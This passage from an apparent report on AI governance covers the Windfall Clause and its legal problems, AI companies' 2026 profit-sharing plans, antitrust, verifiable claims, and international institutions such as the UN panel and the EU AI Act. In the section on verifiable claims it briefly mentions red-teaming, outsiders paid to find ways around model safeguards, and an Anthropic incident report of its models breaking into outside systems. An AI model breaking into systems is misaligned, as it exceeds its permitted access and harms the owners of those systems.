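Reliable comparisons over time would require asking the same questions year after year. Zhang and Dafoe had planned further surveys in the United States, Europe and China, but Dreksler and colleagues were still complaining in 2025 about the lack of long-run data. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made a start by putting the same core questions to about 1,300 American adults in early 2026 and again that summer, using a panel recruited by random sampling instead of volunteers.

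## The Windfall Clause and other company commitments

Respondents to the 2018 survey thought AI was more likely than not to put large numbers of people out of work within ten years. GovAI's best-known proposal for companies, the windfall clause, addressed an extreme case in which AI causes mass unemployment and makes a few companies richer than any in history. A company that signed the clause would bind itself to give away part of its profits if they grew that large.

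The idea first appeared in a short conference paper, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), which defined a windfall as profits that no firm could earn without fundamental breakthroughs in AI that transform the economy. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) added a payment schedule, a legal analysis and replies to objections in a full report of the same name. They presented the Clause as a starting point for discussion and were "not very confident" that anyone should adopt it. OpenAI helped fund the report, and O'Keefe had moved there by the time it came out.

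### The payment schedule

The report ties payments to a company's annual profit before tax, measured as a share of that year's world output. A dollar threshold that seems very high today could be ordinary after decades of fast growth. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its band. The middle column of the table assumes world output of $120 trillion, a round figure close to the International Monetary Fund's recent estimates.

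| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Rate on profit in this band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of world output, would owe nothing on the first $120 billion. It would owe 1% of the next $1,080 billion, which is $10.8 billion, and 20% of the remaining $1,200 billion, which is $240 billion. The total is $250.8 billion, about 10.5% of its profit.

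O'Keefe and colleagues meant these rates only as an illustration. The 1% band roughly matches what a typical large American company already gives to charity. Its purpose is to get companies used to paying while the sums are small, and to make it harder for them to argue later that they never meant the promise seriously. In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach that band, and Apple's profit was about 0.06% of world output. Apple has since reached it. For the 2024 financial year it reported about $123 billion before tax, or 0.11% of world output, so as a signatory it would have owed roughly $120 million.

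### AI revenue in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are much further from a windfall than their growth might suggest. Their combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $100 billion by July 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI at over $40 billion and Anthropic at a reported $65 billion.

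The Clause counts profit, what remains after a company has paid for its computers and staff. Even if the two companies merged and all that revenue were profit, they would make less than $120 billion and owe nothing. A company that kept 20% of its revenue as profit would need revenue of $600 billion, about nine times Anthropic's in July, to make its first payment. It would need $6 trillion, about 92 times Anthropic's, to reach the 20% band.

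The whole industry could succeed by investors' standards without producing a windfall. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, reported estimates that companies need $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion a year in additional AI revenue by 2030 to justify their spending. At a 20% profit margin, that would mean $480 billion to $600 billion in profits across all of them. A single company would have to earn $1.2 trillion in annual profits, twice the higher figure, to reach the clause's 20% band.

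### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues expected a signatory to gain goodwill from customers, recruit more easily and face less hostility from governments. On recruitment, they cited a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. A single promise about a remote possibility would probably have a much smaller effect.

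The better argument for the clause is political. A government facing mass unemployment might tax or seize the assets of a company making trillions, and one that had already agreed to share might get milder treatment. Union Minière, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo and made huge profits from the atomic bomb project, is a loose precedent. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a check for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had earned.

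A signatory would start to receive these benefits immediately but might never have to make the payments. O'Keefe and colleagues thought the project was urgent because, as Dafoe had argued in his research agenda, companies will make such promises more readily while nobody knows who will get rich.

"The Windfall Clause" describes signing as a "costly signal" of good intentions. But a promise that costs a company almost nothing when it signs reveals little about its intentions, and the paper's argument that signing is legal depends on that cost being low.

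### The legal argument

Directors have to act in their company's interests, which limits how much they can give away. O'Keefe and colleagues focused on the law of Delaware, where a large share of major American corporations are registered. Delaware courts seldom second-guess directors' business decisions, and they accept that charity can benefit a company, but gifts must be "reasonable". The courts have used the tax code as a guide to what is reasonable, and it let companies deduct gifts of up to 10% of taxable income. In the only case on this question, they approved a settlement that included a gift to a museum, which one side valued at 15% to 17% of the company's net income. Payments under the Clause could exceed the 10% guide, because the report's schedule would require a company to pay more than 10% of its profit once that profit passed about 1.9% of world output, and about 18% if it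 reached 10% of world output.

According to the report, a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors make it. For example, in 2005 Facebook, which had been valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stock options that eventually made him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a company of that size, but nobody thinks the directors were wrong to grant the options, because in 2005 such an outcome was very unlikely.

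To show how cheap the promise could be, O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onward. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They discounted by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives $1.08 billion, which a large technology company could still easily afford.

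The same calculation gives a higher cost for a company that expects to succeed soon. If the company had a 10% chance of owing $250 billion every year from 2036, the expected cost, discounted to 2026, would be about $106 billion, which its directors could not justify by goodwill alone.

The leading AI companies now have a legal form better suited to the Windfall Clause. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025. Delaware law requires directors of these corporations to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, so they have more room to give money away than the directors O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind.

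To make the clause enforceable, the report recommends an ordinary contract in which the recipient does something in return, such as setting up a body to distribute the money. American courts also tend to enforce promises to charities even when the charity gives nothing back. Shareholders who objected would have about three years from the signing to sue, so they could not wait for the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest further protections, including making the company pay the recipient's legal fees and giving the recipient access to any AI that would help the company in court.

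### Ways out of the promise

A company might try to avoid paying by moving profits to a subsidiary. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the Clause bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits. Paying the money to shareholders first would be illegal, because a company must set aside what it owes before it pays dividends.

If a company that had signed the Clause sold its technology to one that had not, the proceeds would count as profit. Suppose an AI system is worth $3 trillion, of which $1 trillion would go to shareholders and $2 trillion to the Clause's recipients. If the company sold the system for $1.5 trillion, shareholders would keep only $500 billion at the same rates, less than they would get without the sale. They would gain only if the price were above $3 trillion, in which case the Clause's recipients would gain too.

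This reply works if everyone knows what the system is worth, but a company could sell early, when a windfall still looks unlikely. If it sold a technology for $100 billion and that technology later earned trillions for someone else, no one would owe anything under the Clause.

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone could draft a clause tightly enough to prevent evasion. In a critique from 2020, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he pointed out that the drafters must work on a normal budget, years before a company with trillions at stake starts looking for loopholes. If they spent $10 million to protect $10 trillion, the company could outspend them by a million to one. By comparison, Leike put the ratio at less than a thousand to one in the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's sued two activists who mostly defended themselves.

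His figures are too high for the schedule in the report. He imagined that a company with $11 trillion in profits might rationally spend $10 trillion on lawyers, but with world output of $120 trillion, the company would owe about $2 trillion and would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. One reader also replied that spending on lawyers has diminishing returns, because a judge eventually has to decide on the evidence. Both corrections lower the amount a company would spend, but it would still have an enormous incentive to search for a flaw in a contract that nobody could rewrite.

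*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student, argues that under English law a company might break the contract and risk being sued. If the company that owes $250.8 billion refuses to pay, has a 40% chance of losing in court and spends $5 billion on lawyers, its expected cost is 0.4 × $250.8 billion + $5 billion, or about $105 billion. Leaving aside the damage to its reputation, paying would cost the company less only if its chance of losing was at least 98%.

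The recipient's position is weakest if the company breaks the contract before the profits arrive, for example by selling the technology early. English courts do not award damages for losses they consider "remote speculation", and a judge might well put a claim to a share of world output in that category. The promise could therefore be hard to enforce in England because a windfall is so unlikely, even though that same improbability makes the promise acceptable under Delaware law. Courts can sometimes order a company to do what it promised, but not if the promise was a pure gift or if the order would force the company to break a contract with an innocent buyer.

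The most useful suggested fix is to promise shares instead of cash. English courts treat some kinds of shares as unique, so they are more willing to order a company to hand those shares over. The author saw no foolproof solution and shelved the project in 2023.

### Rivals and investors

If only some companies sign, investors may prefer the others, where they can expect to keep more of any windfall. Careful companies would then find it harder to raise money than careless ones. O'Keefe and colleagues called this a valid concern, and they too suggested paying in shares. A signatory could sell new investors a class of shares with a prior claim on profits, so the Clause would not reduce their return. Existing shareholders would then bear the cost, and they have to approve many such changes. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that if the Clause could not avoid creating bad incentives, it might not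 be worth pursuing.

*The Windfall Clause* treats reduced innovation as a smaller concern. The high rates apply only to profits so unlikely that they make up little of a company's present value, and even at the top rate the company keeps half. This argument is convincing for most companies, but less so for those whose investors are paying mainly for the small chance of an enormous success.

### Who would spend the money

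O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three possible recipients: a fund in which experts choose the most effective projects, a trust that belongs equally to everyone alive, and a fund that uses AI for agreed goals such as ending hunger. They wanted any recipient to be accountable and to give people everywhere a say, but they left the design for later.

The choice matters a great deal because even a windfall is small when divided among everyone. The $250.8 billion in the example comes to about $30 a year for each person on Earth. Divided among 50 million people who had lost their jobs, it would come to about $5,000 each. Providing everyone with $40,000 a year, as Bostrom envisions, would require an economy many times larger than today's.

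The report suggested letting companies influence how the money is spent, to win their support. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects that the Clause would mainly benefit companies' managers. Profits normally go to shareholders, who are numerous and want different things. A chief executive who helped direct hundreds of billions of dollars in donations would have more power than under ordinary corporate governance, and so more reason to race for the windfall. Giving the money to an independent recipient would largely remove this problem, but would make the Clause less attractive to the people who have to sign it.

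### Tax and antitrust law as alternatives

O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxing the windfall would usually be more legitimate than private giving and easier to enforce, and they did not intend the Clause to replace taxes. Their main argument for the Clause was that taxes mostly benefit the country that collects them. If the winning company is American, a worker in Bangladesh who loses a job to its products has no claim on the tax revenue. They also thought governments were unlikely to tax AI companies for the benefit of the whole world, while a company might volunteer to share its windfall. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the Clause as a middle-ground approach, since taxes might not be enough if a few laboratories earned monopoly profits.

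Breaking up the winner might not be possible. American antitrust law forbids anticompetitive ways of gaining or keeping a monopoly, but it allows a company to be a monopoly and to charge monopoly prices. If AI naturally favors a single supplier, the winner might have done nothing illegal.

### From profit caps to share funds

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. GovAI says the idea inspired the Partnership on AI's Shared Prosperity Initiative, but the initiative soon changed focus. In its 2023 guidelines, it asked companies to consider the number and quality of jobs when designing a product, which would reduce the need for redistribution afterwards.

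In 2020, OpenAI's structure was the closest thing to the Clause. From 2019, its first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company. If $1 billion of investment had grown to $1 trillion, investors would have kept $100 billion and the non-profit would have received $900 billion.

OpenAI gave up the cap in October 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in May that a cap made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of ordinary shares and the right to more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If OpenAI does fairly well, this may give the foundation more than the cap would have, because investors might never have reached their limit. But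 in a windfall, which the cap was meant for, the foundation would probably get much less than under the cap.

In October 2026, shortly before going public, Anthropic announced its own fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would commit 5% of its shares if stockholders approved. The board could add 2% each time the company's value rose by a further 50% above a set baseline. If the 50% rises compound, a tenfold rise would include five of them and could bring the fund's stake to 15%. The money might go to charities or directly to particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI.

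Anthropic's plan solves some of the Clause's problems. It starts now, it does not depend on reported profits, and the shares gain value along with the company. But the board decides whether to make the increases, and the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic. O'Keefe and colleagues relied on an independent recipient who could sue, and a subsidiary is unlikely to sue its owner. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or receive its money. Anthropic says the fund and earlier pledges together would commit about 20% of the company's shares to public benefit.

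*Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that both companies called sharing imperative because AI could disrupt people's livelihoods. The companies also had political reasons to volunteer. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, with the shares going into a national wealth fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). In July, even President Trump hinted at a public "contribution" from the industry, though he gave few details (Chow, *Trump hints at public 'contribution' from US AI firms, sparking speculation*, 2026).

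O'Keefe and colleagues had predicted that the threat of taxes or expropriation would make companies more willing to share their gains. They were less accurate about how companies would share them. The proposals of 2026 involve equity and take effect well before any company earns 1% of world output, and the American ones would mainly benefit Americans.

### Antitrust, safety cooperation and patents

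Companies that want to cooperate on safety have to consider antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that restrict competition. In a 2020 technical report, O'Keefe looked at past American antitrust decisions that involved national security, because governments were starting to see AI as a strategic technology.

The telephone company AT&T shows why such cases are hard to predict. In 1956 it kept its manufacturing arm with help from the Defense Department, which valued the company's military work. In the early 1980s the Defense Department again opposed a break-up, but the government broke the company up anyway. An AI company that is important to the military may therefore get gentler treatment, but this is not guaranteed.

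Good intentions do not fully protect an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society whose engineers refused to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings, but the Court would not make an exception for dangerous goods and services. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or divide up customers as automatically illegal, and judge most others by their overall effect on competition.

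Sharing test methods or warning each other about flaws should therefore cause little trouble. An agreement among the leading companies to delay new models would be much riskier, because it would keep better products from customers. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with any safety-minded project that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. A one-sided promise like this is safer than a deal between two market leaders, which might look like an agreement not to compete. A delay required by law, such as the 60 to 90 days Amodei has asked for, avoids this problem because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

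Patents could also have decided who controls AI. In 2020, Nathan Calvin and Jade Leung wrote what they called a preliminary analysis of the legal rules and the practices of selected companies and governments. A company that enforced patents on basic methods could shut out competitors or charge them for every model. In practice, the large companies have mostly held such patents without using them against researchers. Google, for example, owns a patent on dropout, a standard technique for training neural networks, but people everywhere use it freely. Secrecy has turned out to matter more than patents, which require the owner to publish the invention. The leading companies now protect their best models by not revealing how they work.

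### Claims that outsiders can check

Secrecy makes it hard to know whether a company is keeping its promises. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes promises by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to benefit humanity, and examines how anyone could hold the companies to them. Such general promises are almost impossible to test. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a paper led by OpenAI with contributions from GovAI researchers, examined how developers could make more precise claims and give outsiders the evidence to check them.

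Rival companies need such evidence as much as the public does. In the race models, a company cuts corners on safety partly because it expects others to. If it could confirm that a competitor was spending months on safety tests, it could do the same with less risk of losing the race.

The paper proposed ten measures. Four concern institutions: third-party audits, "red teams" that attack a system to find its weaknesses, rewards for outsiders who report bias or safety problems, and sharing information about accidents. Three concern software: records that let investigators trace what a system did, research on explaining its decisions, and techniques that protect personal data. The last three concern hardware: secure chips, precise measurement of how much computing power a project uses, and more computing power for universities so academics can test companies' results.

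The institutional measures have made the most progress. Leading companies now routinely use red teams before a major release and publish some of the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid outsiders to find ways around their models' safeguards. Government institutes and independent groups test some models before release. Anthropic's 2026 account of its models breaking into outside systems is the kind of incident report the paper recommended, although the company assessed its own conduct.

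Computing power has also become a regulatory tool. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But regulators depend largely on the developer's own figures, and chips that could prove how a company had used them are still mostly at the research stage.

Outside testers, too, usually see only what the developer agrees to show them, and a developer that dislikes their conclusions can show them less next time. They cannot check some claims at all, such as Anthropic and OpenAI's assurance that their secret cryptographic findings pose no immediate threat.

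## Centralized or fragmented international institutions

Researchers at FHI also asked what international institutions AI would need, because contracts and audits bind only the companies that agree to them and a national law binds only the companies its government can reach. Peter Cihon and Matthijs Maas, both affiliated with GovAI, and Luke Kemp of Cambridge compared one central organization with many separate ones. Cihon also studied technical standards, which can spread between countries without a new treaty. Bostrom took the most radical position, arguing that the world might survive some inventions only with much stronger policing and global governance.

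### Lessons from trade and the environment

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States vetoed it at the G7 the next year, and negotiations moved to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. While the talks continued, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* what the history of other international institutions would suggest for AI. They defined centralization as placing an issue under one umbrella body, and fragmentation as leaving it to a patchwork of organizations with different members and often different rules. Trade is mostly centralized under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental governance is fragmented across hundreds of separate agreements.

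Cihon and colleagues counted political power as an argument for centralization, since a central body usually has more of it. Governments negotiating environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade restrictions for fear of breaking WTO rules. Environmental bodies have no one above them to settle conflicts, and they have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged countries to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost thirty years to agree to phase them down. But the WTO's power is also a danger, since some of the environmental treaties may have needed the trade restrictions that their negotiators were afraid to include.

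A single body should also cost less and be easier to take part in. Each environmental agreement tends to have its own meetings, staff and reports. Unlike rich countries, poor countries and campaign groups often can't send people to all the meetings. In AI, separate organizations would also have to compete for the same few machine learning experts.

One argument against centralization is that large institutions are slow to reach agreement. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later talks covered much more than tariffs, though. Both also took place within the same trade system, so the example is better evidence that extra members slow negotiations than that centralization does.

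A central body can also fail all at once. Anyone who wants to influence it has only one target, and Cihon and colleagues pointed to accusations of undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. A fragmented system fails completely only if every part of it fails. Suppose five bodies each handle a different danger from AI, and each has an independent 20% chance of failing. The chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, but the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, which matters more if any one of the dangers could be catastrophic.

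Every agreement has to trade breadth (how many members it has) against depth (how strict its rules are). Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement wanted the United States to join but did not expect the Senate to ratify strict obligations. They settled for national pledges and reviews, which a president could accept without the Senate, but the United States later left anyway. Cihon and colleagues saw some promise in dividing a subject such as autonomous weapons among several treaties, so that powerful states could accept at least a few of them.

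Fragmentation also allows forum shopping, in which governments take a question to whichever organization is likely to give the answer they want. This often favors powerful countries. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade body to a specialist agency and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. But forum shopping can also break a deadlock. Campaigners frustrated by slow UN talks on landmines took the issue elsewhere and won a treaty banning the mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined.

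The need for coordination could also favor either centralized or fragmented institutions. A single body can avoid contradictory rules, but separate organizations sometimes resolve their differences without one. It took nearly half a century for the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and many later treaties to come together in the World Trade Organization.

### A conditional verdict

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be better than a patchwork, but that a poorly designed one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation" if it blocked later attempts. A central body would need real power, a manageable mandate and ways to adapt, such as periodic renegotiation or rules that expire. The paper was more cautious than a proposal from a year earlier, in which all three authors, with Leung and others, had urged a UN panel to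 support specialized central agencies.

They expected fragmentation to last for the time being, and advised governments to keep asking about three things:

- **Conflict:** whether the organizations' rules and principles contradict each other.
- **Coordination:** whether the organizations take steps to complement each other's work.
- **Catalyst:** whether the patchwork fills gaps in governance without anyone directing it.

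To find out, they suggested surveying experts, mapping which organizations cite one another, and using software to look for contradictions between documents. They did not specify how much conflict or how many gaps would show that fragmented institutions had failed, so supporters and opponents of a central body could each interpret the same results as support for their view.

The companion paper, *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), applies the same trade-offs to high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task. Such machines would strengthen the arguments both for and against centralization. Governments might badly need a powerful body that could act for all of them, but the technology could change so quickly that a body designed in advance would have the wrong mandate. The paper ends with the same two recommendations, to pay close attention to institutional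 design and to monitor the patchwork of institutions.

Cihon and colleagues recognized that the number of organizations might not be the real problem. The WTO may have been powerful mainly because the United States supported it, and only partly because it was centralized. In December 2019, two months before they presented the paper, the WTO's appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

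### Standards without a treaty

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon 2019) had already examined a more modest form of coordination, international standards. A standard is a published set of agreed requirements or methods, such as those for testing a product or managing a risk. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write them, and following them is usually voluntary. Standards spread because governments put them into treaties, regulations and contracts with suppliers, and because customers ask for them. WTO members have also agreed to base their technical rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. A company in one country may therefore adopt a safety test written in another without either government signing a new agreement.

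According to the Future of Humanity Institute, such standards for advanced AI could build trust between states and between competing labs, keep developers' attention on safety, and let labs share threats and remedies without encouraging a race. With a standard form for reporting a dangerous flaw, for example, a lab could tell rivals what to guard against without giving them any code. This would avoid much of the trade-off that Bostrom described in his paper on openness.

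Cihon also saw that standards would be weak for fundamental research and for systems that a company doesn't sell, because there are no buyers to insist on them. He thought that AI researchers and others would have to make a deliberate effort to get standards adopted there. This limitation has become serious now that Anthropic and OpenAI keep their most powerful models to themselves.

The European Union is testing the approach on a large scale. Companies that follow approved European standards are presumed to meet the matching requirements of its AI Act. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and the first won approval only in 2026. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, partly because companies had no finished standards to follow.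 Standards for the most advanced models face a more basic difficulty, because most people agree that they matter but it is often unclear what people mean by "standards", as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes.

### Bostrom's urn

Standards help developers who are willing to cooperate, but Bostrom considered cases where some people want to cause a disaster or stand to gain enough to risk one. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

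Real nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities. In his main example, Bostrom imagined that Leo Szilard had instead discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could ban research in nuclear physics, but once the method became known, it would have to control glass, metal or electricity.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defined devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. In the default condition, governments cannot reliably prevent crimes by individuals and small groups, nothing reliably makes states cooperate, and people's motives vary so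 much that a few would use a terrible weapon even if doing so ruined them too.

Bostrom described several ways in which the world could be vulnerable:

| What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | The bomb made of glass, metal and a battery | Extremely reliable policing in every country |
| A few powerful states gain by causing devastation | Nuclear weapons that make it safe to strike first | Global governance strong enough to keep the peace |
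| Many people each gain from an act that does slight damage | A climate far more sensitive to greenhouse gases | Global rules, with enforcement in each country |
| A discovery has a hidden danger | A bomb test that sets fire to the atmosphere | Foresight and an agreement not to run the test |

Ordinary policing would not be enough against a bomb that anyone could make. If one person in ten million would use it, a world of eight billion people would have 800 attackers. Stopping 99% of them would still let eight through, and stopping 99.9% would let through an average of 0.8. Policing would also have to work everywhere, because a single country that could not or would not control its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom therefore thought the world might need stronger global governance as well as stronger policing.

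In the most extreme version of his argument, Bostrom described a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts human officers to suspicious behavior. The obvious objection, which echoes a worry in Dafoe's research agenda, is that such a system would be ideal for a tyrant. One reader defended Bostrom in a comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay about his paper. The reader said that Bostrom had discussed the downsides and had called mass surveillance necessary only if a certain kind of black ball existed, such as a biological weapon with which one person could kill billions.

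This defense is fair, but it leaves open how likely the black ball is. Bostrom thought the case for surveillance and global governance was roughly as strong as the hypothesis was probable. Suppose that these measures would reduce the chance of devastation from 90% to 10% in a vulnerable world, and that in any world they carry a 20% risk of permanent tyranny, an equally bad outcome. If there is a 10% chance that the world is vulnerable, there is an 8% chance (0.1 × 0.8) that the measures prevent devastation, which is less than the 20% risk they create. If the chance that the world is vulnerable is 50%, the chance that they prevent devastation rises to 40%, and the case for them looks strong. Nobody has a reliable estimate of any of these numbers. Survival so far doesn't help much, since the hypothesis concerns technologies that people have yet to invent.

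Bostrom considered developing the system in advance and using it only if a black ball appeared. He called this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepted that it would be risky even if nobody intended to activate it. The danger seems greater than "risky" suggests, because the people with access to the system would also decide when the emergency began and ended.

### What governments have built

After the American veto, the idea of a scientific panel led in 2020 to a smaller partnership linked to the OECD. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, along with an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel, which has 40 members, first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the report's central problem, that by the time the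 evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act.

The UN's AI panel came eight years after Canada and France proposed a global panel, but it produced a report within four months of its first meeting. It could work quickly partly because it has no power over anyone. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares the panel with the scientific bodies on climate and biodiversity, which lose authority if they become too political or too remote from politics.

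National AI safety institutes have more technical expertise. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU, but not China, founded an international network of these institutes to test models together and compare methods. The British and American institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, and the network later changed its name to emphasize measurement and evaluation. The institutes' access to models still depends mostly on companies' consent. The American institute agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, to evaluate their models before release, as Tanner and colleagues reported.

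The strongest legal powers belong to a regional body, the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. These powers reach American companies because those companies want European customers. Cihon and colleagues compared arrangements of international organizations, so they gave little attention to the possibility that one large market could regulate AI well beyond its borders.

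### Nuclear and climate bodies as models

Many proposals for a stronger institution borrow from other fields. In 2023, OpenAI's founders suggested that superintelligence might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea of such an agency for AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, warned that people who proposed such analogies seldom examined them in detail. It expected several overlapping institutions instead of one. IAEA inspectors can measure uranium, and the nearest equivalent in AI is large computing centers, but a trained AI model is a file that someone can copy.

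*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Trager 2024) sorts the possible tasks into four kinds of institution. The table compares these with older organizations and with what exists now.

| Proposed institution | Main task | Similar organization | Closest counterpart in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | The UN climate panel | The UN scientific panel |
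| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance | The IAEA | None worldwide; the AI Act in the EU |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines | The World AI Cooperation Organization, though it has made few clear commitments |
| AI Safety Project | Bring leading researchers together to work on safety | The physics laboratory CERN | None; the safety institutes' joint tests are far smaller |

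Governments have thus made most progress on collecting evidence, which requires them to give up little control, and very little on checking compliance, which would require them to give up a great deal. A framework convention could help them move from collecting evidence to checking compliance. States would first sign a treaty with general duties and later add stricter protocols. The 1987 agreement on the ozone layer was such a protocol. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examined the prospects for a framework convention on AI. Such a convention resembles the modular central body that Maas, Cihon and Kemp had thought most promising, but it works only if states agree to the later protocols.

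### The costs of fragmentation so far

The predicted duplication has appeared. In one week of July 2026, the UN dialogue, an AI summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency and a forum on the information society all met in Geneva. The G7 had discussed AI in France three weeks earlier, the United States had held a summit in Washington, and another conference followed in Shanghai. A ministry with two AI specialists cannot follow all of these meetings, even if holding several in one city saves on travel. Standards work has the same problem. In ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a British official called for more coordination between standards bodies to avoid duplication.

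These costs have not kept most countries away. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the UN dialogue, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts the number at nearly 170. But attendance is weak evidence of influence, and small delegations may have had little say.

Forum shopping has also appeared, mostly through powerful states setting up their own forums. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). No Western country signed. The United States leads a separate group, Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories and deals mainly with supply chains for chips and AI. Schoemaker (2026) argues in *The Politics of Inevitability* that competing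 American, Chinese and UN models leave countries with little capacity fewer real choices. Kazakhstan, which joined both the Chinese and the American group that summer, is a partial counterexample.

In 2020 Cihon and colleagues noticed that leading AI companies seemed more interested in the OECD than in UN meetings. The companies are now prominent in both kinds of forum. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lunch with the G7 leaders in June, and a new UN-backed commission includes both technology executives and heads of state. Their involvement gives governments more technical knowledge, but it also shows that companies with enough staff can lobby many organizations at once, so fragmentation protects against corporate influence less than it might seem to.

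Contradictory rules, the problem in the hydrofluorocarbon case, are harder to find. So far, the rules differ mainly in strictness. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government asks developers to voluntarily give it up to 30 days of access before a release, while the EU can compel cooperation. A company can usually satisfy both. Governments do disagree about principles. According to EJIL: Talk!, the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law at the UN dialogue, but a joint statement by China and a large group of developing countries did not mention human rights.

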